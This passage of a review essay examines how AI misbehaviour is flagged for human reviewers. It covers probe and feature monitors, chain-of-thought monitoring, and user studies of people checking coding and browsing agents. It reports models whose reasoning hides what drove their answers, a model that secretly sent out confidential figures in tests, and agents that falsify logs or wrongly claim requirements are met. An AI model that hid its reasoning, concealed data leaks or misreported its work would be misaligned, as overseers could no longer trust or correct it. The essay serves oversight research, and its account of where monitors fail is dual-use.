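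A reasoning monitor works on text instead. Many models write out their working before giving a final answer. This working is called a chain of thought, and a second AI model can search it for signs of misbehaviour.

Developers who use probes or features must first decide what counts as a sign of trouble. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) traces deception in a small model to features labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring Information", but notes that there is no standard definition of a deception feature, so people who pick them by hand may be biased or mistaken. An agent that rightly refuses to reveal a password might also activate the "secrets/confidentiality" feature. Probes can have a similar problem. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some probes separated deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly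 but also reacted to text that was merely about deception.

### A risk flag for an agent's next action

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a risk flag for AI agents that use tools such as a database search or an email program. Their monitor averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens (words or parts of words) before each action. It converts the averages into sparse-autoencoder features and passes these to a probe, which rates the action as low, medium or high risk. In their proposed design, the system then allows the action, sends it for review or blocks it.

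They trained the probe on recorded agent runs and tested it on others. For the model GPT-OSS 20B, it rated 987 actions as follows:

| True risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 876 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 69 |

The probe rated 90.3% of the actions correctly, but a rule that called every action low-risk would have scored 88.8%. The probe gave a high rating to 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, a sensitivity of 71%, and a low rating to 17. Reviewers who looked only at actions rated medium or high would check 136, and one in 50 of the actions they skipped would be high-risk.

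Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign the risk levels they treated as correct. Logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands counted as high-risk, while lookups mostly counted as low-risk. An action's risk level therefore may not match how harmful it is. For example, opening a confidential salary file could count as low-risk because the agent only read something. A probe that had learned the keyword rule perfectly would then leave that action unflagged, and this would not lower its test score.

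Tatsat and Shater want the feature labels to help reviewers see what set off a flag. The labels of the leading risk features in a second model, Gemma 3 27B, make sense because they all concern passwords, accounts or logging in. For GPT-OSS, one label is "password generation / programming", but others are "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". A reviewer who saw only the last two might dismiss a correct warning.

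A short list of features can also leave out most of what drives a score. Tatsat and Shater tested this on a companion probe, which predicts whether the agent needs a tool at all. When they removed the probe's ten leading features for GPT-OSS, the probe's answer changed on four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing the leading 200 changed only one answer in ten. A reviewer who saw five feature labels from the Gemma probe would therefore learn little about why it gave its answer.

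On the held-out runs, probes trained on the raw activations predicted both risk and the need for a tool more accurately than the features did. Tatsat and Shater kept the features because people can inspect them. But no reviewers took part, so we don't know whether the labels help people enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

The threshold matters too. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, using activations from a second model that processes the agents' logs. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would score a random positive example above a random negative one 97.9% of the time. Yet it detected only 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even at the 2% rate, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms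 on different turns were independent.

A sensitivity of 56.8% is also well below the about 74% needed for flags to break even in the earlier example, where reviewers without flags would have read every run.

### Watching the wrong features

A feature can be a good detector in tests and still be a poor choice for a panel of safety signals. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in five stages: deciding what to look for, extracting features, testing whether they affect the model's output, changing the prompts, and using the features as monitors.

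The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the beach, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the answer and much less active when it was the giver's name.

To test whether the model depended on these features, Munigety removed 15 of them at once. The model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts, down from 100%, so it had other ways to reach the answer. Munigety infers that a monitor tracking the "Mary" feature would miss cases in which the model reached "Mary" another way. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it. When Munigety left the model intact and used the features as monitors, they caught 99% to 100% of cases.

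Tests with new names are better evidence that a panel can contain the wrong features. For eight names outside the original 16, the most active feature was never one of the top ten. It was instead one of three others, including one that responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The autoencoder already contained these three features, but Munigety's selection missed them because it used only the original names. Similarly, a company that picked its features using known kinds of sabotage might miss the ones that respond to a new kind.

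A single feature also accounts for little of the model's activity. The most selective one explained 3.4% of the variance in the activations, or how much they differ from prompt to prompt. All 15 together explained 30.7%, and the full autoencoder explained 99.7%. Munigety warns that the rest may also be relevant to the model's answer. But much of it may concern the place, the object or the sentence structure, so we can't treat the other 96.6% as missing safety evidence. A feature that explains little of the variance may still be the right one to watch, as a pressure gauge may be in a plant with many other instruments.

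Designers with room for only a few features might choose the most selective ones. Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activity when its name was the answer by its activity when the same name was the giver. The next table compares this ratio with how much removing the feature lowered the model's preference for the right name (normally about 3.7).

| Feature for | Selectivity ratio | Effect of removal |
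|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |

A panel of the three most selective features would show Sid, Eve and Adam, whose average effect is 0.39. It would leave out Jane, Tom and Mary, whose average is 1.05. Across all ten features that Munigety tested, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. (Munigety writes that Sid, Eve and Adam had the three smallest effects, but the effect for Dan, at 0.41, was smaller than Adam's.)

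A flag may also not need a large causal effect. Smoke is a good sign of a fire even though it doesn't cause one. Detection depends more on a feature being active whenever the event occurs. Munigety's features passed this test even with reworded prompts, although their effect on the output fell by more than half. Causal evidence is still useful, because a signal that merely accompanies a behaviour may stop doing so after further training, and the monitor would then miss the behaviour.

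Rewording the prompts also raised the monitors' false-alarm rate from about 1% to 4%. If 2% of cases were real and the monitor caught all of them, this would cut the share of flags that were correct from 67% to 34%.

These results come from one templated task in a very small model, with a small autoencoder and no human operators. Munigety expects the general pattern to hold with a larger autoencoder, but not the exact numbers.

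### Reasoning that leaves out an influence

A reasoning monitor can only flag what the model writes down, although written reasoning otherwise seems like a better source of flags because people can read it without interpreting features.

Emmons and colleagues argued that monitors become dependable when a task is too hard for the model to solve without reasoning, because the reasoning then can't be a story that the model adds to an answer it already has. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on difficult classification tasks. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

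They had the model diagnose each case many times with a particular detail, such as the patient's sex, and many times without it. If the model is correct a share *p*₁ of the time with the detail and *p*₀ without it, the detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the model is correct 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. Another AI model then checked how often the reasoning used the detail. If the reasoning used it in fewer than a fifth of the correct answers, some of the reasoning must have left out the detail's influence.

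With the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a reason when working out its answers.

These details seem to have worked mainly by shifting the model's reasoning. When the researchers added a detail only once the model had settled on an answer, sex had about 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine entry had about 14%.

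This influence doesn't appear in the reasoning, so no display or training can help a reviewer find it there. The reviewer would have to compare many answers with and without the detail. This would show only how often the detail mattered, not which answers it had changed.

Misbehaviour that requires many planning steps may be easier to detect. In the experiment by Emmons and colleagues, the model probably had to reason about the hidden matter, and monitors caught nearly everything. Bürger and colleagues suspect this will hold whenever a behaviour needs enough consecutive steps, but their own tests used harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

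OpenAI has reported a related problem in a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs and was sometimes empty.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from reasoning alone, and generally harder when the monitor saw everything, but it was easier to monitor from actions alone. Part of the improvement on actions alone came from a test in which both models secretly sent out confidential figures. Astra hid the figures in more conspicuous places, so the monitor caught it more often, even though Astra was no less likely to hide them.

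In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. The researchers had planted something that influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for them. This resembles what happened with the thyroid diagnoses.

OpenAI stresses that Astra is better than Sol at respecting safety restrictions, and that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told it to do so. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This figure is hard to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor, so fewer flags could mean that it misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is less visible. OpenAI is investigating monitors based on activations as an alternative, but developers would then have to choose the right internal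 signals.

### Explanations and highlighted answers

Even with a well-chosen flag, a reviewer has to judge whether the model has made a mistake. Developers often try to help by explaining the model's output or highlighting parts of it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight details of each apartment and the same predictions from the model, but only some participants saw how much weight the model gave to details such as the number of bathrooms.

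In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the last two of the 12 test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected these errors less than people who couldn't. Both groups could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, so seeing the model's workings seems to have led people to overlook evidence they would otherwise have used.

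The fourth experiment supports this explanation. When some participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between those who could see the model's workings and those who could not essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Kunar's students likewise missed fewer cancers overall when the marks always appeared after their first answer. But a message about unusual cases is also a flag, and it helps only if the system can recognise those cases.

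Highlights can make people less likely to notice errors too. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts from a question that they used in their answers. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each, from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

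| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students worked faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. Results varied a lot between students, so the small gain on right answers could be chance, but the larger loss on wrong answers probably isn't. The highlights mark facts the model used, but an error may lie in a fact the model ignored or in how it combined the facts.

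On these figures, highlights increase the total number of correct judgements if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, readers with highlights would make about three more correct judgements per hundred answers, but they would accept 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8. The highlights would then do net harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

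A more recent experiment found that explanations neither worsened nor clearly improved how people dealt with errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had little confidence. When people saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy on the test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where the suggestions were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

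Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into smaller ones and flag any it was less than 80% confident about, so that people could answer them. This helped on some factual and reading questions but made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, people who followed the flags were looking at the wrong evidence. The model's confidence was also a poor basis for choosing questions, since it was similar for right and wrong answers.

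### Internal features beside other evidence

A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no experiment in which human overseers saw safety-labelled internal features beside other evidence. The closest work measures how much probe scores help automated monitors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method by Parrack and colleagues that compares the same monitor with and without the scores. It also reports that Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors on seven kinds of lie, and that every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. An internal warning would be most valuable for those lies, because a reviewer can't find them by reading the transcript more carefully.

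We therefore have to infer from other fields how people would use such features. A label such as "deception" doesn't show where in a log to look, so it is closer to the message "Cancer Present" than to a red circle on an image. We expect it to distract reviewers less from other parts of the log than a circle would, but they might still want stronger evidence before reporting harm in a log without a warning. They might also stop reading sooner if the warnings were usually right, as people did with reliable circles in the letter experiment. But if many labels made as little sense as "motivation / overcoming challenges", reviewers might ignore the labels altogether.

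Researchers could test this with Skitka's design, using labelled features as the flags. Some of the harmful runs would need to trigger no flags but leave visible evidence of harm in the log.

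## How people review AI agents when warnings are present or absent

People who review the work of AI agents already use simpler flags than labelled features, such as failed tests, requests for permission and marks beside completed steps. When an agent writes code, for example, automatic checks can run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A passed check, like the message "Cancer Absent" on a mammogram, reassures the reviewer about code that may still be wrong.

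### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. All knew at least basic Python, the language of the tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

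Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, the agent's code added up members' charges but did not subtract refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

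Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They fixed nine of 12 in the refund task but only one of 12 in the hardest task. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a fix, so a manager could not have used these ratings to decide which work needed a second review.

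Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

Every participant had the checks, so we can't tell how many of the misses the checks caused. A group without them might have tested the code more carefully, or might have missed just as many defects because they were hard to find. Skill played some part, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

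Passing the checks was also probably weaker evidence of a correct solution in this experiment than it is at work. Half of the agent's solutions that initially passed were wrong (a negative predictive value of 50%). Participants could not have known this when they started, and may have trusted the checks as much as the ones they normally use.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had actually performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. This fits the idea that people need to see what they missed to learn from it. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

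### Checking without finding

Most of the people who missed a defect had not simply accepted the passed checks. From their messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits, Dissanayake and colleagues worked out how far each review got:

| What the reviewer did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
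| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the reviewer never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. The students in the space capsule could get the evidence they needed with a few clicks, whereas a code reviewer had to either think of what might be wrong and devise a test for it, or spot the mistake by reading the code, which was on the screen the whole time.

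A display that makes existing evidence easier to see would therefore help only some of these reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could show which requirements the checks have not tested. In the refund task, a note that no check had included a refund might have been enough. They did not test this idea, and such a note would itself be a flag that could distract reviewers from other untested requirements.

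Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect rather than finding it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful work for idleness. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

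### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one person said that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and that this "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues expected a failed check to have the same effect on the next task.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. If the order made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

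The 9% is also strangely low. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the experiment. If a failure only made people more careful for a while, we would expect detection to fall back to about 39%, not far below it. The tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for that. The six people may have been unusually poor at finding defects, or a correct result soon after a failure may be especially reassuring. (The researchers give 40% for all the defects that came after a failure, but 13 out of 35 is 37%.)

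In the space capsule study, by contrast, seeing the aid make an early mistake still protected students after it had made 20 correct diagnoses. The difference may be because the students learned that the aid could be wrong, whereas the programmers saw the checks catch the agent's mistake and may have learned that the checks work.

If people do become less alert after a single success, occasional failures won't protect users of a reliable agent from silent defects. An agent that is right 95% of the time produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, so most silent defects would occur long after the last visible failure.

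### What developers treat as a warning

Professional developers also decide for themselves which signs to examine more closely. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now.

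The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never sought out its reasoning. They took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had lost track of the task. When tests failed, they used the failures to find the code that needed attention. Otherwise, they often skimmed the agent's plan, its summary or the list of changes for anything that looked out of place.

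Developers often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, though they knew this depended on the quality of the tests. But some had the agent write the tests as well, and an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so that its faulty code passes. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then stop reading the code. That would save a lot of reading, but it would catch only problems that somebody had thought to test for.

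A silent defect may not show up in any of these cues. The code passes its checks, the run takes a normal amount of time, and the summary leaves out the defect because the agent did not detect it.

How closely the developers looked also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This is a sensible way to use limited attention. Some developers also trusted an agent more when they did not know a code library well enough to judge its use, which is harder to defend. They had the least chance of noticing a mistake there, so they had more reason to ask for help from someone who knew the library.

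These are developers' own accounts, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes got through.

Some agents also flag actions in advance by asking for permission, so a careful reviewer can still prevent harm. But some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed associated careless supervision with approving commands without examining them. If one request in 200 is harmful and each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, a reviewer spends over an hour for each harmful request found, which makes it tempting to approve everything. Developers can avoid some of these requests by setting rules in advance. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a list of things the agent must never delete, which works even when the developer isn't paying attention.

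### Green check marks on an agent's log

Agents that browse the web leave long logs, which designers have tried to make easier to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which a person supervises an agent as it uses a web browser. Magentic-UI lists each action beside screenshots of the pages the agent visited, and it asks for approval before an action that can't be undone.

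In one study, participants ran several tasks at once on the existing screen. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. When asked to approve an action, several wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

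The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations still suggest a problem with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows that process but leaves out details that might reveal a mistake.

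For the last study, the researchers built a new screen around the list. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

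| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers recognised, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with both screens. Accuracy rose slightly with the new screen because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old one. With so few participants, the 41-second saving could also be due to chance. The increase in participants' confidence is a little more certain, but its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

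The check marks may explain why participants became more confident in wrong answers. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that requirement got a green check mark. Reviewers who saw a column of check marks may have thought someone had already checked the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise this possibility, but they changed many parts of the screen at once, so we can't separate the effect of the check marks from the effects of the highlights and links.

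The test may also overstate how well people would do with the old screen in everyday work. Participants had about five minutes per answer and full use of a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in daily life.

The list of assumptions addresses a different kind of missing evidence, since a log of actions doesn't naturally include choices the agent never considered or sources it never opened. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and only two participants noticed. Participants liked seeing assumptions spelled out, but some worried that a short list meant the system had left something out.

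### A list of things to verify

Telling reviewers which claims to check sounds safer than showing them a green check mark, because it directs their attention to possible mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first saw an answer and explanation from the language model GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes.

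Half of them also received a list of points to verify, which GPT-4 had written and ranked as high, medium or low priority. For one Lojban translation, the list gave high priority to looking up two verbs and low priority to asking whether an idiom might change the meaning. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one point on the list was likely to help a non-expert discover the error, but often fewer than half of the points were likely to help.

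People given a list of points to check answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without it. In the first of two waves, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, which had different instructions and a bonus for correct answers, there was no significant difference. The list therefore didn't help, even though people had time to follow up on the points it flagged.

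Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but scored no higher than the 75% they would have gotten by accepting every answer from GPT-4. After their research, both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute such results to confirmation bias. Someone who has read a persuasive explanation may look for facts that confirm it and give less weight to others. But the questions were also hard for people without training, who may have misread honest research. We can't tell from the results how much confirmation bias and the difficulty of the questions each contributed.

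In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, showing people the opposing case had a more promising effect. They asked 192 people four similar questions each and let them query an older model whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer. The odds they gave that answer typically rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other participants.

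People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this comparison was not planned. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a reliable improvement. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Arguments for both sides may therefore reduce deference to the model without making people much better at judging which side is right.

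### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, detect anomalies, and stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

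The experiments give little reason to think that making people aware of a system's limits is enough. Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants that the checks were incomplete, and Recchia and colleagues told theirs that the model was right most of the time but not always. Both groups still accepted many wrong answers, much as Skitka's student participants kept missing unannounced events after their training.

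An overseer also needs cues that something may be wrong. Gaube and colleagues list some that a system could provide, such as outputs that break a rule of the field, valid estimates of the system's confidence, and signs that it is working on cases unlike those in its training. The cues must be displayed clearly and early enough for someone to act, and the overseer needs standards for what counts as a problem. The refund defect would have been easier to find if the system had compared its balances with a separate calculation, because the mismatch would have given reviewers a cue without their having to devise a check themselves.

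Some cues appear only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish the person who checks individual outputs from the people who track the system's performance over days or weeks. A radiologist may correct one AI report, while someone else looks for a gradual rise in missed diagnoses. A random audit of unflagged agent runs is an example of this slower kind of oversight.

Gaube and colleagues recommend alerts and priorities to help overseers handle too much information, but these can cause neglect in the ways described earlier. Leaving them out can also cause problems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, without marking which grades were doubtful. Many participants tried to check everything,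 which allowed about 15 seconds per answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline grades. In effect, they chose their own flags, which can also mislead. If the AI confidently gives a wrong answer full marks, a reviewer who reads only borderline cases will not see the mistake.

Employers also influence the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A grader with a quota of 82 answers in 20 minutes may understand automation bias but have no time to guard against it.
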